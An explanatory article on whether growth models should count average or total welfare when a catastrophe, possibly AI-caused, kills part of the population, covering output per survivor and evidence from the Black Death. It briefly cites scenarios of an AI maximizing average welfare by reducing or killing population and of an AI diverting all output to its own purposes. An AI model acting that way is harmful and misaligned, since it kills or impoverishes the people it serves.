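# Average versus total welfare in growth models when a catastrophe kills part of the population

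## How growth models add up welfare, and when population size matters

A growth model is a set of equations for how an economy's output, capital and consumption change over decades or centuries. Economists often add a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses how much of each year's output people consume and how much they invest. The planner compares possible futures using a social welfare function, a rule that turns a whole path of consumption into a single number. Growth theory mostly uses two such functions. The average objective (also "Millian", after John Stuart Mill, or "per-capita") adds up over time the utility of the average person alive at each date. The total objective ("Benthamite", after Jeremy Bentham) multiplies average utility at each date by the number of people alive before adding up over time.

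The choice between total and average welfare hardly matters for many questions, but it matters a great deal for a partial loss, meaning an event that kills a share ψ (psi) of the population, where 0 < ψ < 1. Suppose a disaster kills one person in ten but spares the machines, buildings and land. If the survivors live as before, total welfare falls by a tenth and average welfare stays the same. If each survivor ends up with more to consume, average welfare rises. Economists now use these models to weigh faster growth from artificial intelligence against the chance that it kills people, so the choice has started to affect conclusions about mass death.

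### The planner's problem

N is the number of people alive, C is total consumption, and c = C/N is consumption per person. Each year the economy produces output from capital and labor. The planner uses the output that people do not consume to replace worn-out capital, and then to add new capital. More consumption today therefore means less capital and less consumption later.

The planner adds up utility rather than consumption, because an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. A utility function u(c) converts consumption per person into well-being. The planner discounts future utility at a yearly rate ρ (rho) simply because it is in the future, so utility t years ahead gets the weight e^(−ρt). At ρ = 3%, utility a century away counts for about 5% as much as utility today. The population grows at a yearly rate n.

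The shape of u does much of the work in everything that follows. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper on how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for AI-driven growth, uses the form most common in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

The parameter γ (gamma) is the curvature of utility, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half of what it was if γ = 1, a quarter if γ = 2 and an eighth if γ = 3. The constant ū sets the consumption level at which utility is zero, where being alive counts the same as being dead.

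Jones picks ū to fit what Americans appear to pay for safety. A year of life in the United States is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If today's consumption is one unit, today's utility is then 6 for every value of γ, but γ determines how much further it can rise. With γ = 1, doubling everyone's consumption raises utility from 6 to about 6.7, and each further doubling adds the same amount. With γ = 2, the first doubling raises utility to 6.5, and utility stays below 7 however much consumption grows. With γ = 3, the limit is 6.5.

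That ceiling affects how much risk a planner accepts. In Jones's simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of ending humanity. A planner with γ = 1 runs the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, accepting a 4% chance of extinction for a 57% rise in consumption. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) try values of γ from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1, because most estimates from people's actual behavior are in that range.

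### Two objectives and the cases between them

With this notation the average objective is

W(average) = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) dt

where the integral runs from today into the indefinite future. The total objective puts the population inside:

W(total) = ∫ e^(−ρt) N(t) u(c(t)) dt

Growiec and Prettner treat these as the two ends of a single family, with population raised to a power ν (nu) between 0 and 1:

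W(ν) = ∫ e^(−ρt) N(t)^ν u(c(t)) dt

Setting ν = 0 removes population from the formula and gives the average objective, while ν = 1 gives the total objective. For values in between, the weight rises less than proportionally with population. At ν = 0.5, for example, a population twice as large gets about 1.4 times the weight. The formula has a second parameter, for aversion to inequality, which at its extreme makes the planner consider only the worst-off person. The examples here assume that everyone alive at a given date consumes the same amount, so this second parameter has no effect.

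Growiec and Prettner write u(C), the utility of total consumption, where the formulas above have u(c), the utility of consumption per person. Their discussion requires the per-person version. They warn that an AI maximizing the Millian function would prefer a small population, and that this "could mean anything from birth control policies to outright killing". A smaller population can raise that function only if u depends on consumption per person. If u depended on total consumption, a death that left C unchanged would leave welfare unchanged too.

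### Why modelers treat the choice as harmless

Suppose the population grows at a fixed rate n from a starting size N₀, so that N(t) = N₀e^(nt). Put this into the total objective:

W(total) = ∫ e^(−ρt) N₀ e^(nt) u(c(t)) dt

Move the constant N₀ outside and combine the two exponentials:

W(total) = N₀ ∫ e^(−(ρ−n)t) u(c(t)) dt

The number N₀ now multiplies the welfare of every future the planner might consider, so it cannot change their ranking. The remaining integral is the average objective with ρ − n in place of ρ. This lower rate is the effective discount rate, the rate at which the planner marks down future welfare after accounting for population growth. The same steps give ρ − νn for the general form.

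With ρ = 3% and n = 1%, a planner under the total objective discounts the average person's utility at 2%, because more people will be alive to enjoy it. Utility a century ahead then counts for 13.5% of today's instead of 5%. HET Website's *Population Growth*, a page in Gonçalo Fonseca's online history of economic thought, defends this adjustment on grounds of fairness. If the planner uses ρ alone, a person born into a large later generation is discounted twice, once for living later and again for having many contemporaries.

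Jones relies on this result when he notes in one sentence that constant population growth or decline would only change ρ to ρ − n, so his formula already covers it. Growiec and Prettner use it to cover both welfare criteria with one set of tables. Their simulations leave out N, so they appear Millian, but they suggest that Benthamite readers treat the discount rate in each column as already net of population growth.

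The choice of objective is therefore a choice about one parameter, the effective discount rate, but it can have a large effect. Growiec and Prettner consider a planner who knows that AI will eventually cause extinction, with curvature 1.5 and AI-driven growth of 30% a year. At an effective discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts the AI only if extinction comes at least 196 years after it takes over. At 1%, the minimum is 613 years. With ρ = 3% and population growth of 2%, the minimum is therefore 196 years under the average objective and 613 under the total. If the population shrinks, n is negative and the total objective discounts the future more heavily than the average one. This case matters because demographers project that world population will peak and then decline.

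The two objectives also lead to different amounts of saving. In the standard one-good growth model, the planner adds capital until its return, net of depreciation, falls to ρ + n under the average objective or to ρ under the total objective, and the economy then settles there. With the same 3% and 1%, the return settles at 4% under the average objective and 3% under the total objective, which therefore leads to more capital per person. Still, an economist whose estimate of ρ could be off by a percentage point or two has little reason to argue about whether to include n, which probably explains why so many papers address the choice only in a footnote or not at all.

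### Who weighted utility by population

Growiec and Prettner describe the population-weighted function as the usual one in the standard Ramsey-Cass-Koopmans growth model. This is a fair description of current practice, but the original papers were different.

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed a community that "goes on for ever without changing either in numbers" or in its capacity for enjoyment, and he let utility depend on the community's total consumption. With a fixed population, average and total utility differ only by a constant factor, so Ramsey did not have to choose between them. He remarked that probable population growth was a reason to save even more, which agrees with the total objective, though he did not work it out. In his main case he also refused to discount future utility, calling the practice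 "ethically indefensible", and the rule he derived would have his illustrative family on £500 a year save about £300 of it.

Ramsey wrote that the most serious factor he had neglected was the possibility that future wars and earthquakes would destroy the nation's accumulated capital. His model cannot represent the reverse case, in which a disaster kills people but leaves capital intact, because its population never changes.

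Koopmans (1965), in the Vatican proceedings *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, modelled a growing population and explicitly considered whether to weight utility by population. He wanted to avoid discounting for the same reason as Ramsey. He found he could do so only by comparing welfare per head, which he called "this close escape for virtue". If he weighted utility by population, he would have to discount at a positive rate.

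Giving every person who ever lives equal weight means setting ρ = 0 in the total objective, so the effective discount rate becomes −n. The weight on the average person's utility then grows without limit as the date moves further into the future. At every date, a sacrifice would benefit a larger population later, so there is always a reason to postpone consumption and no consumption path is best. To avoid this, the planner must either discount future people's utility because they live later or stop weighting each date by its population. Koopmans took the second option, which gives each date equal weight and gives each person less weight the more contemporaries they have. He did not present this as a settled moral view, since he thought the problem was too unfamiliar for anyone to choose a criterion in advance. He proposed trying different criteria to see which consumption paths they implied.

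It is harder to tell whether Cass maximized average or total welfare, because an integral of discounted per-capita utility looks the same whether the author ignored the number of people or subtracted population growth from the discount rate. Spear and Young's history of these papers, *Optimum Savings and Optimal Growth*, compares his Stanford thesis with the article he published in 1965. The thesis maximized "the total of the discounted utility of per capita consumption", with no weight for population size, and Cass added population growth only in the published version. HET Website reports that this version still discounted at ρ alone, which would make it an average objective applied to a growing population. But Spear and Young also quote a footnote in the article that mentions an "effective social discount rate", which would fit a rate from which Cass had already subtracted population growth.

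According to the HET Website, the explicit population-weighted form, with ρ − n in the exponent, comes from Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz in 1970. Fonseca prefers it because he sees no good reason to make a generation rather than a person the basic unit of welfare. He also notes its drawback, which is Koopmans's dilemma again, since the sum is finite only if ρ is greater than n.

Of the three economists in the model's name, one assumed a constant population, one deliberately compared welfare per head, and one seems to have started from utility per head and may or may not have weighted it by population later. None of them was asking about population changes that the planner's own decision could cause.

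### Where the equivalence breaks

Replacing ρ with ρ − n requires the population to follow the same path N₀e^(nt) in every future the planner compares. Ramsey made a similar assumption, treating future numbers as predictable and unaffected by economic policy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*. The philosopher Derek Parfit later called decisions in which every option has the same population size "Same Numbers Choices". In these choices, average welfare rises exactly when total welfare does, as Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) point out in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* When population size differs between options, the two measures can rank them differently.

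A partial loss is a choice between different numbers. Suppose it happens at date T and the population afterwards grows at the old rate from its reduced size. From T onward the population is (1 − ψ)N₀e^(nt), and the total objective over those years becomes

(1 − ψ) N₀ ∫ e^(−(ρ−n)t) u(c(t)) dt

If a catastrophe kills a share ψ of the population and the survivors consume what they would have consumed anyway, total welfare from then on is 1 − ψ times what it would have been without the deaths. Average welfare doesn't change, because the average objective doesn't include population size N. In the general form, where population enters as N^ν, the factor is (1 − ψ)^ν, so with ν = 0.5 the death of a tenth of humanity reduces subsequent welfare by about 5%.

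Adjusting the discount rate cannot fix this. A single rate discounts every future on the same smooth schedule, but the deaths are a sudden drop in population that happens only in some futures. The deaths could be modeled as a period of slower population growth. A 10% loss spread over ten years, for example, lowers the population growth rate n by about one percentage point for that decade. But then the futures with and without the disaster need different effective discount rates, and a planner who applies the same rate to both leaves the deaths out of the comparison.

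Jones's model shows how easily this stays hidden. It uses the total objective, and yet N makes no difference to the answer. His planner keeps the AI running as long as

δ × (N/ρ) × v(c) ≤ g × (N/ρ)

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate the AI delivers, and v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption, about 6 in the United States today. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the gain in consumption. N/ρ appears on both sides and cancels because, as Jones explains, all N people share the growth and all N suffer the loss if the world ends. If the AI instead kills a share ψ of the population and the survivors consume as before, the condition under the total objective becomes δ × ψ × v(c) ≤ g. Population size still cancels, but ψ remains. Under the average objective the left side is zero, so the planner runs the AI however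 likely the deaths are.

If a catastrophe kills a share ψ of the population, utility per survivor must rise by the factor 1/(1 − ψ) to keep total welfare unchanged. Under Jones's calibration, which sets today's utility at 6, survivors would need the following multiples of today's consumption. These figures assume that the deaths happen now, the population stays smaller by the same proportion, and the extra consumption is permanent.

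| Share killed (ψ) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 5% | 1.37 | 1.46 | 1.65 |
| 10% | 1.95 | 3.00 | no amount is enough |
| 20% | 4.48 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

For small losses, the curvature of utility barely matters and the exchange rate between population and consumption is the value of a year of life, so losing 1% of the population lowers welfare about as much as losing 6% of consumption. For larger losses, the upper bound on utility becomes important. With γ = 2, even infinite consumption for the survivors could not make up for the death of more than one person in seven.

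The table is calculated for a population that never catches up. If births closed the gap after 30 years, then with ρ = 3% and n = 1% the loss under the total objective would be about 45% of the permanent loss, because about that share of the weight falls in the first 30 years.

The average objective includes no such compensation. If a tenth of the population dies and higher output per survivor raises consumption per survivor by 1%, the planner counts the event as a gain. The planner would count the same gain if half the population had died and consumption per survivor had still risen by 1%.

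## What happens to output per survivor when people die and capital does not

Under the average objective, a partial loss of population counts as a gain whenever the survivors end up consuming more, so it matters how much more they could consume. In growth models, this depends on capital per survivor, the capital stock K divided by the living population N. Capital per survivor rises if a catastrophe kills people but leaves machines, buildings and roads intact. How much output per survivor rises as a result depends on how much extra capital can produce without extra workers.

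Suppose a disaster kills half the population overnight and damages nothing else. The survivors inherit everything the dead owned, work as they did before and save the same fraction of their income.

### The standard economy

Most growth models use some version of the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = K^α (AN)^(1−α)

Y is total output and A is the level of technology, which determines how productive each worker is. The exponent α is the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital. Economists usually set it at about one third. If capital and workers both double, so does output. If only capital doubles, output rises by much less, because each worker already has the most useful machines.

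Suppose 100 people own capital worth 300 and produce 100 a year, and a disaster kills 50 of them but leaves the capital intact. Total output falls 37%, to 100 × 0.5^(2/3) = 63, but output per survivor rises 26%, from 1 to 1.26. Capital per survivor has doubled, which gives the same result, since 2^(1/3) = 1.26.

Wages rise by 26% too, because labor has become scarce. Capital has become plentiful, so each unit earns 37% less, and in the example its yearly return before wear and tear drops from 11% to 7%. But each survivor owns twice as much capital, so income from capital per survivor also rises by 26%.

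If the disaster kills a share ψ of the population, output per survivor rises by a factor of 1/(1−ψ)^α. With α at one third, output per survivor rises by 3.6% when 10% of the population dies and by 0.3% when 1% dies.

The Cobb-Douglas form also assumes that capital can replace labor fairly easily. The elasticity of substitution, which measures this, is 1 for Cobb-Douglas and lower when production needs people and machines in nearly fixed proportions. Growiec and Prettner treat human thinking as a bottleneck of this kind until machines can do all of it. With an elasticity of one half, the gain in the example is 20% instead of 26%, and no death toll could raise output per survivor by more than 50%. If every machine needed a fixed crew, half the machines would stand idle and the survivors would gain nothing.

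### How the gain fades

The survivors have more capital per person than their saving can sustain. Suppose people save 24% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, the population grows at n = 1% and technology at g = 2%. Before the disaster, annual investment equals 8% of the capital stock. That replaces the 5% that wears out and lets capital grow by 3% a year, matching the combined growth of population and technology. After the disaster, people save the same share of a smaller output, so investment equals only 5% of the capital stock, which replaces what wears out and adds almost nothing.

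The speed of the return follows from the ratio of capital to output, z = K/Y. With a saving rate s and a depreciation rate d, capital grows at the rate s/z − d. Output grows at α times that rate plus (1−α)(n + g). Subtracting one from the other gives the change in the ratio:

dz/dt = (1−α) × [s − (n + g + d) z]

The ratio z stops changing when it equals s/(n + g + d), which is 3 in the example. Any gap between z and that level shrinks at a constant rate of (1−α)(n + g + d), or 5.3% a year, so half the gap closes in about 13 years. Groth (2014), in *Transitional dynamics. Barro-style growth regressions*, a chapter of lecture notes, derives the same speed for economies close to their long-run path and uses the same parameter values.

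Output per survivor starts 26% above the old path, and this lead shrinks to 14% after 13 years, 7% after 26 and 2% after 50. Output per survivor still grows throughout, at about 1% a year at first and then gradually faster until it reaches the old 2%, so the survivors do not become poorer. Added up over the whole return to the old path without discounting, the lead is worth about five years of ordinary output per person.

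Economists disagree about the speed of the return. Groth gives a plausible range of 2% to 9% a year, or a half-life between 7.6 and 35 years. Barro and Sala-i-Martin argue in their textbook that 2% fits the data better. McQuinn and Whelan, in *Solow (1956) as a Model of Cross-Country Growth Dynamics*, attribute the slow estimates to the mistaken assumption that technology grows at the same rate in every country. Groth lists their own estimates with those between 5% and 9%. The return is also faster if people save a smaller fraction of their income when capital is abundant.

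Groth points out that the formula produces the 2% estimate only if the capital share is about 0.75, which is hard to defend unless capital includes people's education and skills. But skills die with the people who have them. Using 0.75 in the formula for the initial gain would give a 68% rise in output per survivor, because the calculation would treat the survivors as if they had acquired the schooling of the dead. If only physical capital survives, the initial gain is still 26%, and a share of 0.75 for physical and human capital together only makes it fade more slowly, with a half-life of about 35 years.

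The best-known real case is the opposite one, in which capital per worker fell. *Using the Solow Growth Model*, a teaching notebook, describes West Germany after the Second World War, where bombing and ground fighting had wrecked the capital stock. The country closed half the gap to its prewar growth path within 12 years, close to the 13 that the formula gives. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the fall in output must have had causes other than lost capital. Output per worker had fallen below a third of its prewar level, and with a capital share of one third, a shortage of capital could explain that only if about 96% of the capital per worker had gone. The 12 years therefore reflect the recovery of the rest of the economy as well as the rebuilding of capital.

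### Land

Survivors can let surplus machines wear out, but land does not wear out. Adding land Z with an income share λ (lambda) gives

Y = K^α Z^λ (AN)^(1−α−λ)

In the long run, capital returns to its usual ratio to output, and output per person varies with land per person raised to the power λ/(1−α). With a land share of 5%, the exponent is 0.075, so doubling land per survivor raises output per survivor by a factor of 2^0.075, or about 5%. The immediate gain is 30%, which is larger than without land, and it fades to 5% instead of zero.

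In a farming economy where land earns 20% of income, the same calculation gives a lasting gain of 23%, provided the population stays smaller. *Malthus*, a set of lecture slides by Wellschmied (2023), models an economy where the population adjusts until output per person reaches a level set by the natural birth rate. Extra land per person then leads to more people, and in the long run output per person doesn't depend on the amount of land.

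### The fully automated economy

In a fully automated economy, where machines can do all the work, output is proportional to capital. Growiec and Prettner get there by dividing production into physical action and the instructions that direct it. Machines supply the physical action. Instructions can come from human minds or from software running on computers, and in simplified notation their function is

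Y = F(aK, A(hN + bK))

Here a is the physical action that a unit of capital performs, h is the average person's skill, and b is the thinking that computers do per unit of capital. F has constant returns to scale. The plus sign matters most, because it means that human and machine thinking add together, so an economy with enough computers can do without the human part. As capital per person grows, hN becomes negligible next to bK. Both inputs to F are then proportional to capital, and output settles at a constant multiple of it:

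Y ≈ BK

Total output does not depend on the population, N. In the example, 50 survivors with capital worth 300 still produce 100, so output per survivor doubles. If the disaster kills 90 people, the remaining ten still produce 100, and output per survivor rises tenfold.

This gain doesn't fade, because capital grows at the rate sB − d, which does not depend on the number of people. Total output therefore follows the path it would have followed without the deaths, and half as many people share it. The gain would shrink only if the population recovered. The convergence rate, (1−α)(n + g + d), is likewise zero when the capital share is 1. Under full automation, the returns to capital no longer diminish. Reed College's *Solow Growth Model*, a set of lecture notes, explains that extra capital alone cannot sustain growth in the standard model because of diminishing returns, but that it could in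 a model without them.

| Share killed (ψ) | Standard economy: total output | Standard economy: output per survivor | Automated economy: total output | Automated economy: output per survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.7% | +0.3% | unchanged | +1% |
| 10% | −6.8% | +3.6% | unchanged | +11% |
| 50% | −37% | +26% | unchanged | +100% |
| 90% | −78% | +115% | unchanged | +900% |

These immediate effects fade in the standard economy, as described above, but last in the automated economy. The automated economy also grows much faster, and the gains from the deaths are small compared with that growth. At Growiec and Prettner's upper figure of 30% a year, output doubles in under three years and grows tenfold in under nine, with or without any deaths.

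Other economists derive the same production function in different ways. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) models machines as perfect substitutes for human labor, so every input can be accumulated and no fixed factor limits output. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, shows that once computers can do all the work that growth requires, output becomes additive in labor and computing power instead of multiplicative.

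Restrepo's version covers the years before labor's share of income reaches zero. Suppose labor earns a share σ (sigma) of income when half the population dies. Output falls by a fraction σ/2, and output per survivor is multiplied by 2 − σ. That is a gain of 50% if labor's share is one half and 90% if it is one tenth. Computing power in the model keeps growing regardless of the population, so the survivors' gain increases over time until it reaches 100%.

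That economy is still some way off by Restrepo's own figures. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18, so eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all existing computers. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that computing power will keep growing as it has. They also argue that his assumption of constant returns may fail, because materials, space and energy could limit growth even when machines do all the work.

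A scarce input of that kind would slow the automated economy, but the survivors would still gain. Suppose output depends only on capital and a fixed supply of energy. Returns to capital now diminish, but total output still doesn't depend on how many people are alive, so if half the population dies, output per survivor still doubles.

A task that only people can do would make much more difference. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), computers take over cognitive work long before physical work. In the paper's calibration, labor's share of income then settles near one half, and it falls to zero only if physical work can eventually be automated too. If labor and capital combine as in the standard economy and each earn half of income, the death of half the population raises output per survivor by 41%. With the same growth and depreciation rates as before, half the initial gap closes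 in about 17 years.

### What the gain depends on

All of these gains assume that the capital survives. If a disaster destroys half the capital along with half the people, the standard economy shrinks to half its size and output per survivor stays the same. Fixed land would raise it by about 3.5% at first. If the disaster kills half the people and destroys three quarters of the capital, output per survivor falls by 21% in the standard economy and by 50% in the automated one. Automation magnifies both the gain from having more capital per survivor and the loss from having less. The loss doesn't fade either, because the automated economy has no long-run path to return to.

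Surviving capital needs upkeep. Suppose there are too few people to maintain it all, and the yearly rate of wear rises permanently from 5% to 10%. In the standard economy, output per survivor still rises 26% at first, but the gain disappears within 11 years and output per survivor ends up 22% below its old path.

In an automated economy, the upkeep of capital depends on the AI. In one of Growiec and Prettner's failure scenarios, the AI stops working after it has replaced human-made machines with robot factories and specialized computers that people can neither run nor maintain. The capital stock would be intact but useless, so having more of it per person would not help the survivors. They would have to rebuild with their own labor, possibly from a primitive level of technology.

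The gain also depends on the survivors being able to organize production. A disaster on this scale would break up firms, supply chains and governments, which in the model means a fall in overall productivity. In the standard economy, a 21% fall in productivity cancels the immediate gain if half the population dies, and a 3.5% fall cancels it if a tenth dies. In the automated economy, the corresponding falls are 50% and 10%, provided the machines need no human organization. West Germany's output in 1945 was far lower than its loss of capital could explain, which suggests that disorganization can reduce productivity by much more than these amounts.

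The formulas treat workers as interchangeable, though real workers are not. Restrepo uses the term bottleneck work for tasks an economy needs to keep growing, which may include producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure. Until machines can do those tasks, an economy that lost most of its power engineers would lose far more output than the average death toll implies. By contrast, if everyone who died was retired, total output would not fall, and output per survivor would double even in the standard economy. The example also keeps technology on its old path, though fewer people may produce fewer ideas. In Restrepo's automated economy, growth in computing power sets the pace of science, so having fewer people would not slow it.

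Finally, the survivors have to own the capital. Ownership matters less in the standard economy, because a survivor who inherits nothing still earns a 26% higher wage. In Restrepo's automated economy, wages cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and the deaths do not change that cost. So a survivor who inherits nothing gains nothing, and the whole gain goes to the owners of capital. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* proposes sharing some of the output through transfers. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI systems might gain enough political power to decide how income is divided.

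The owners might be AI systems rather than people. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) separates capital that people own from capital that AI systems own, with each kind earning its own return. If the property of the dead passes to other people, the survivors' income from capital doubles. If it passes to AI systems, income per survivor stays the same while output per survivor rises. In Growiec and Prettner's most direct failure scenario, an AI uses all output for its own purposes. Output per person could then be higher than ever while people's consumption fell to zero. This would be a disaster under the average objective, which depends on consumption, but it would look like a gain if output per person were used in place of consumption.

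## Whether survivors have in fact become richer

Standard growth models predict that if half the people die and their property survives, output per survivor will rise by 26% at first. No modern economy has lost half its people while keeping its machines and buildings, so historical cases test this prediction only partially. Plague killed a comparable share of medieval Europe, but most medieval Europeans were farmers. The influenza of 1918 and the AIDS epidemic in southern Africa struck economies with factories and wage labor, but influenza killed a much smaller share of people and AIDS killed slowly.

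### The Black Death

The Black Death was an epidemic of plague that reached Sicily in October 1347 and spread across Europe and the Middle East over the next five years. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, a survey of the research, put the death toll at about 40% of Europe's population, though other estimates run as high as 60%. They call it a comparatively "pure" shock because it killed people but left equipment, buildings, land and livestock intact. Much of the variation in death rates was also due to chance. Trento lost 80% of its people and nearby Verona 45%, and a city's death rate was unrelated to its size, density or access to trade. Later differences between hard-hit and lightly hit places are therefore more likely to have been caused by the deaths.

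Historians have two rival expectations about how mass death affects survivors' incomes. The Malthusian view, after Thomas Malthus, is that income per person depends on how much land and capital each person has, so it rises when many people die. The Smithian view, after Adam Smith, is that income depends on the size of the market. A large population supports specialized trades and busy trade routes, and a sudden fall in population reduces both.

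In the first years after the Black Death, the survivors became poorer. Farmers left crops in the fields and builders stopped work. English real wages fell by about 20% within two years, and estimated output per head fell by 6% between 1348 and 1349. In Spain, real wages were 9% lower by 1350 and output per head was 3.3% lower. In Florence, real wages rose by 87% for unskilled workers and 27% for skilled workers between 1348 and 1350, yet output per head in northern Italy still fell by about 1.5%. Prices jumped because the survivors had the same amount of money but fewer goods to buy, and English law capped money wages from 1349.

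These falls allow a rough estimate of how much the disorganization reduced productivity. If land earned 40% of income and labor the rest, and half the English population died, the standard formula predicts a 32% rise in output per survivor. A 6% fall instead means that productivity dropped by nearly 30%, or somewhat less if many of the deaths came after the 1349 estimate.

Voigtländer and Voth (2013), in *The Three Horsemen of Riches*, a study of why European incomes rose after the plague, cite wage series in which English wages roughly doubled after 1350, and estimates that output per head rose by about a third and stayed at that level until the Industrial Revolution. The difference matters because the average objective depends on average consumption, and wages can rise at someone else's expense. Crofton, in *The Bubonic Plague of 1349, the Wage-to-Rent Ratio, and the English Peasant*, gives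 the conventional account that the death of almost half the population left landowners with fewer tenants and employers with fewer workers, so rents fell and wages rose. Clark (2016), in *Microbes and Markets*, asks whether the plague also brought lasting gains.

A formula that Jedwab and colleagues take from the economists David Weil and Joshua Wilde shows how wages can outrun output. It compares output per person, y, before and after a change in population:

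y(after) / y(before) = [(1−φ) + φ × (N(before)/N(after))^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

φ (phi) is the share of income that goes to land and natural resources, and ε (epsilon) measures how easily labor and capital can replace them. Wilde estimated ε at 0.6 for England between 1200 and 1750, which means that land and labor replaced each other poorly. Voigtländer and Voth put labor's share of farm income at 60%, so φ is 40%. With these values, if half the population dies, output per survivor rises by 27%. Wages rise by 49%, more than output, because labor's share of income goes up from 60% to 70%. The output figure is close to the observed rise of a third, but the agreement is weaker evidence because Wilde estimated ε from these same plagues. The wage figure is well short of a doubling.

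Part of the explanation is that the wage series probably exaggerate what people earned. They record the daily pay of craftsmen on large building projects and laborers on large farms, but not how many days people worked. By one estimate, peasants worked 264 days a year before the plague and 200 to 210 after it. If daily pay doubled while the working year shrank that much, yearly earnings rose by about 55%. Some historians think higher pay let workers take more leisure, in which case survivors were better off than their output suggests. John Hatcher rejects this, arguing that the average farm laborer in the fifteenth century could not have found 250 days of work at the wages in the published series.

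The arithmetic also implies a lower return on capital, but the evidence for this is mixed. Returns on English perpetual payments secured by land or houses dropped sharply after the Black Death and stayed low into the nineteenth century. That is far too long for a temporary glut of capital to explain, and Clark, who compiled the series, attributes the persistence to people becoming more patient. A larger collection of interest rates by Paul Schmelzing shows no lasting break at the Black Death. He finds that real rates rose in the later fourteenth century because survivors consumed more and credit became scarce.

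Wealth became more equal for about a century after the Black Death. The richest tenth of Europeans owned 65% to 70% of wealth in the early fourteenth century and about 50% by 1450. English wages peaked in the mid-fifteenth century and then declined as the population recovered. In northern Italy, wages and output per head both rose in the fifty years after the plague, then fell from the sixteenth century until the nineteenth.

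Surplus capital wears out within decades, so it cannot explain a gain that lasts for generations. The medieval gain must have come mostly from land, which stayed plentiful because plague kept returning and the population in many parts of Europe went on falling until about 1450. The medieval evidence therefore mostly shows what happens when people have more land and repeated epidemics keep the population from growing back.

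### Where the gain did not appear

In Spain, wages and output per head both fell until about 1400. Wages later rose, but output per head did not. Historians of Spain argue that it was a frontier economy with plenty of land and few people before the epidemic, so extra land was worth little, and the deaths broke up a thin network of markets. Spain's death rate was lower than England's or Italy's, so a harsher epidemic cannot explain the poor result.

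Real wages in Cairo fell during the century after the plague. Stuart Borsch attributes this to Egyptian farming's dependence on irrigation works, which needed the same amount of labor to maintain however many people lived off them. With too few workers, the canals decayed, fields flooded and harvests shrank. Some farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs even harder. English farms relied on rain, so survivors could abandon the poorest soil and work the best. Modern water systems and power grids are more like the Egyptian canals than the English fields, which is the strongest reason to doubt that survivors in a modern economy would gain as the English did.

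Labor scarcity also did little for workers who could not leave their employers. Serfdom declined in western Europe after the plague, while landowners in eastern Europe imposed or strengthened it after 1500. The historian Walter Scheidel concludes that the plague narrowed inequality only where workers could sell their labor.

A region that lost 10% of its people to the plague had 13% to 15% fewer people by 1400 than it would otherwise have had. Jedwab and colleagues take this as support for the Smithian view, because the loss of neighboring towns and customers seems to have hurt the places that remained. By 1500, cities had on average regained their earlier size, mostly because people moved in from the countryside.

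At least 363 European cities had Jewish communities just before the plague, and mobs and rulers killed or expelled half of those communities during it. Many of the victims were merchants, lenders and doctors. Cities that attacked their Jewish residents then grew 30% more slowly per century than cities that protected them. The growth models leave out such losses.

By the same formula, land would matter less today. Weil and Wilde estimate that land and natural resources earn about 30% of income in poor countries. With ε equal to 2, they calculate that halving the population would make those countries 26% richer per person. In a rich country where the share is 5%, the same calculation gives 4%, so survivors there would depend mainly on the shorter-lived gain from surplus machines and buildings.

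### Why European incomes stayed higher

In a Malthusian economy the gain should disappear as the population grows back. Voigtländer and Voth ask why this did not happen across much of Europe, and argue that higher incomes themselves raised the death rate.

As people became richer, they spent a larger share of their income on manufactured goods. Workers moved to the cities to make these goods, and death rates there were about 50% higher than in the countryside. Rulers could tax more income and so fought more wars. Armies and growing trade spread disease. These extra deaths held the population down, which kept land per person and incomes high. In this model the economy can therefore settle at two levels, one with low incomes and fewer deaths and another with higher incomes and more deaths. A small shock fades, but a large enough one moves the economy from the first level to the second.

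Voigtländer and Voth simulate a plague that kills 40% of the population. Income per person settles about 25% higher than it would be without the extra deaths from war, trade and cities. War adds 0.75 percentage points to a yearly death rate of about 3%, trade adds 0.25 and city life 0.15. In the historian Angus Maddison's figures, western European income per head rose by about 30% between 1500 and 1700, close to the simulated gain. In a simulated China with healthier cities and a quarter as much war, the same plague raises incomes only until the population grows back.

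Voigtländer and Voth calibrate their model by choosing parameters from historical estimates and checking whether the results resemble what happened. Some of those choices are loose, such as the figure for deaths from trade, which relies on research into trade and HIV in modern Africa. When they take their lowest figure for war deaths and drop the trade effect, the share of Europeans living in cities still rises to about 6%, compared with 8% in the main version. Prices provide a check that does not depend on the death rates. If survivors were richer and wanted more city goods, those goods should have become more expensive relative to food. English prices for bricks, nails, ironware and linen did rise relative to wheat, peaking 50 to 80 years after the plague.

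This account has an odd implication for the average objective, which includes the gain in consumption but not the loss of years of life. When births and deaths balance, life expectancy at birth is one divided by the death rate. The simulated death rate rises from 3.0% to 3.8%, so life expectancy falls from about 33 years to 26. People in the richer Europe consume about a quarter more each year, but their lives are about a fifth shorter.

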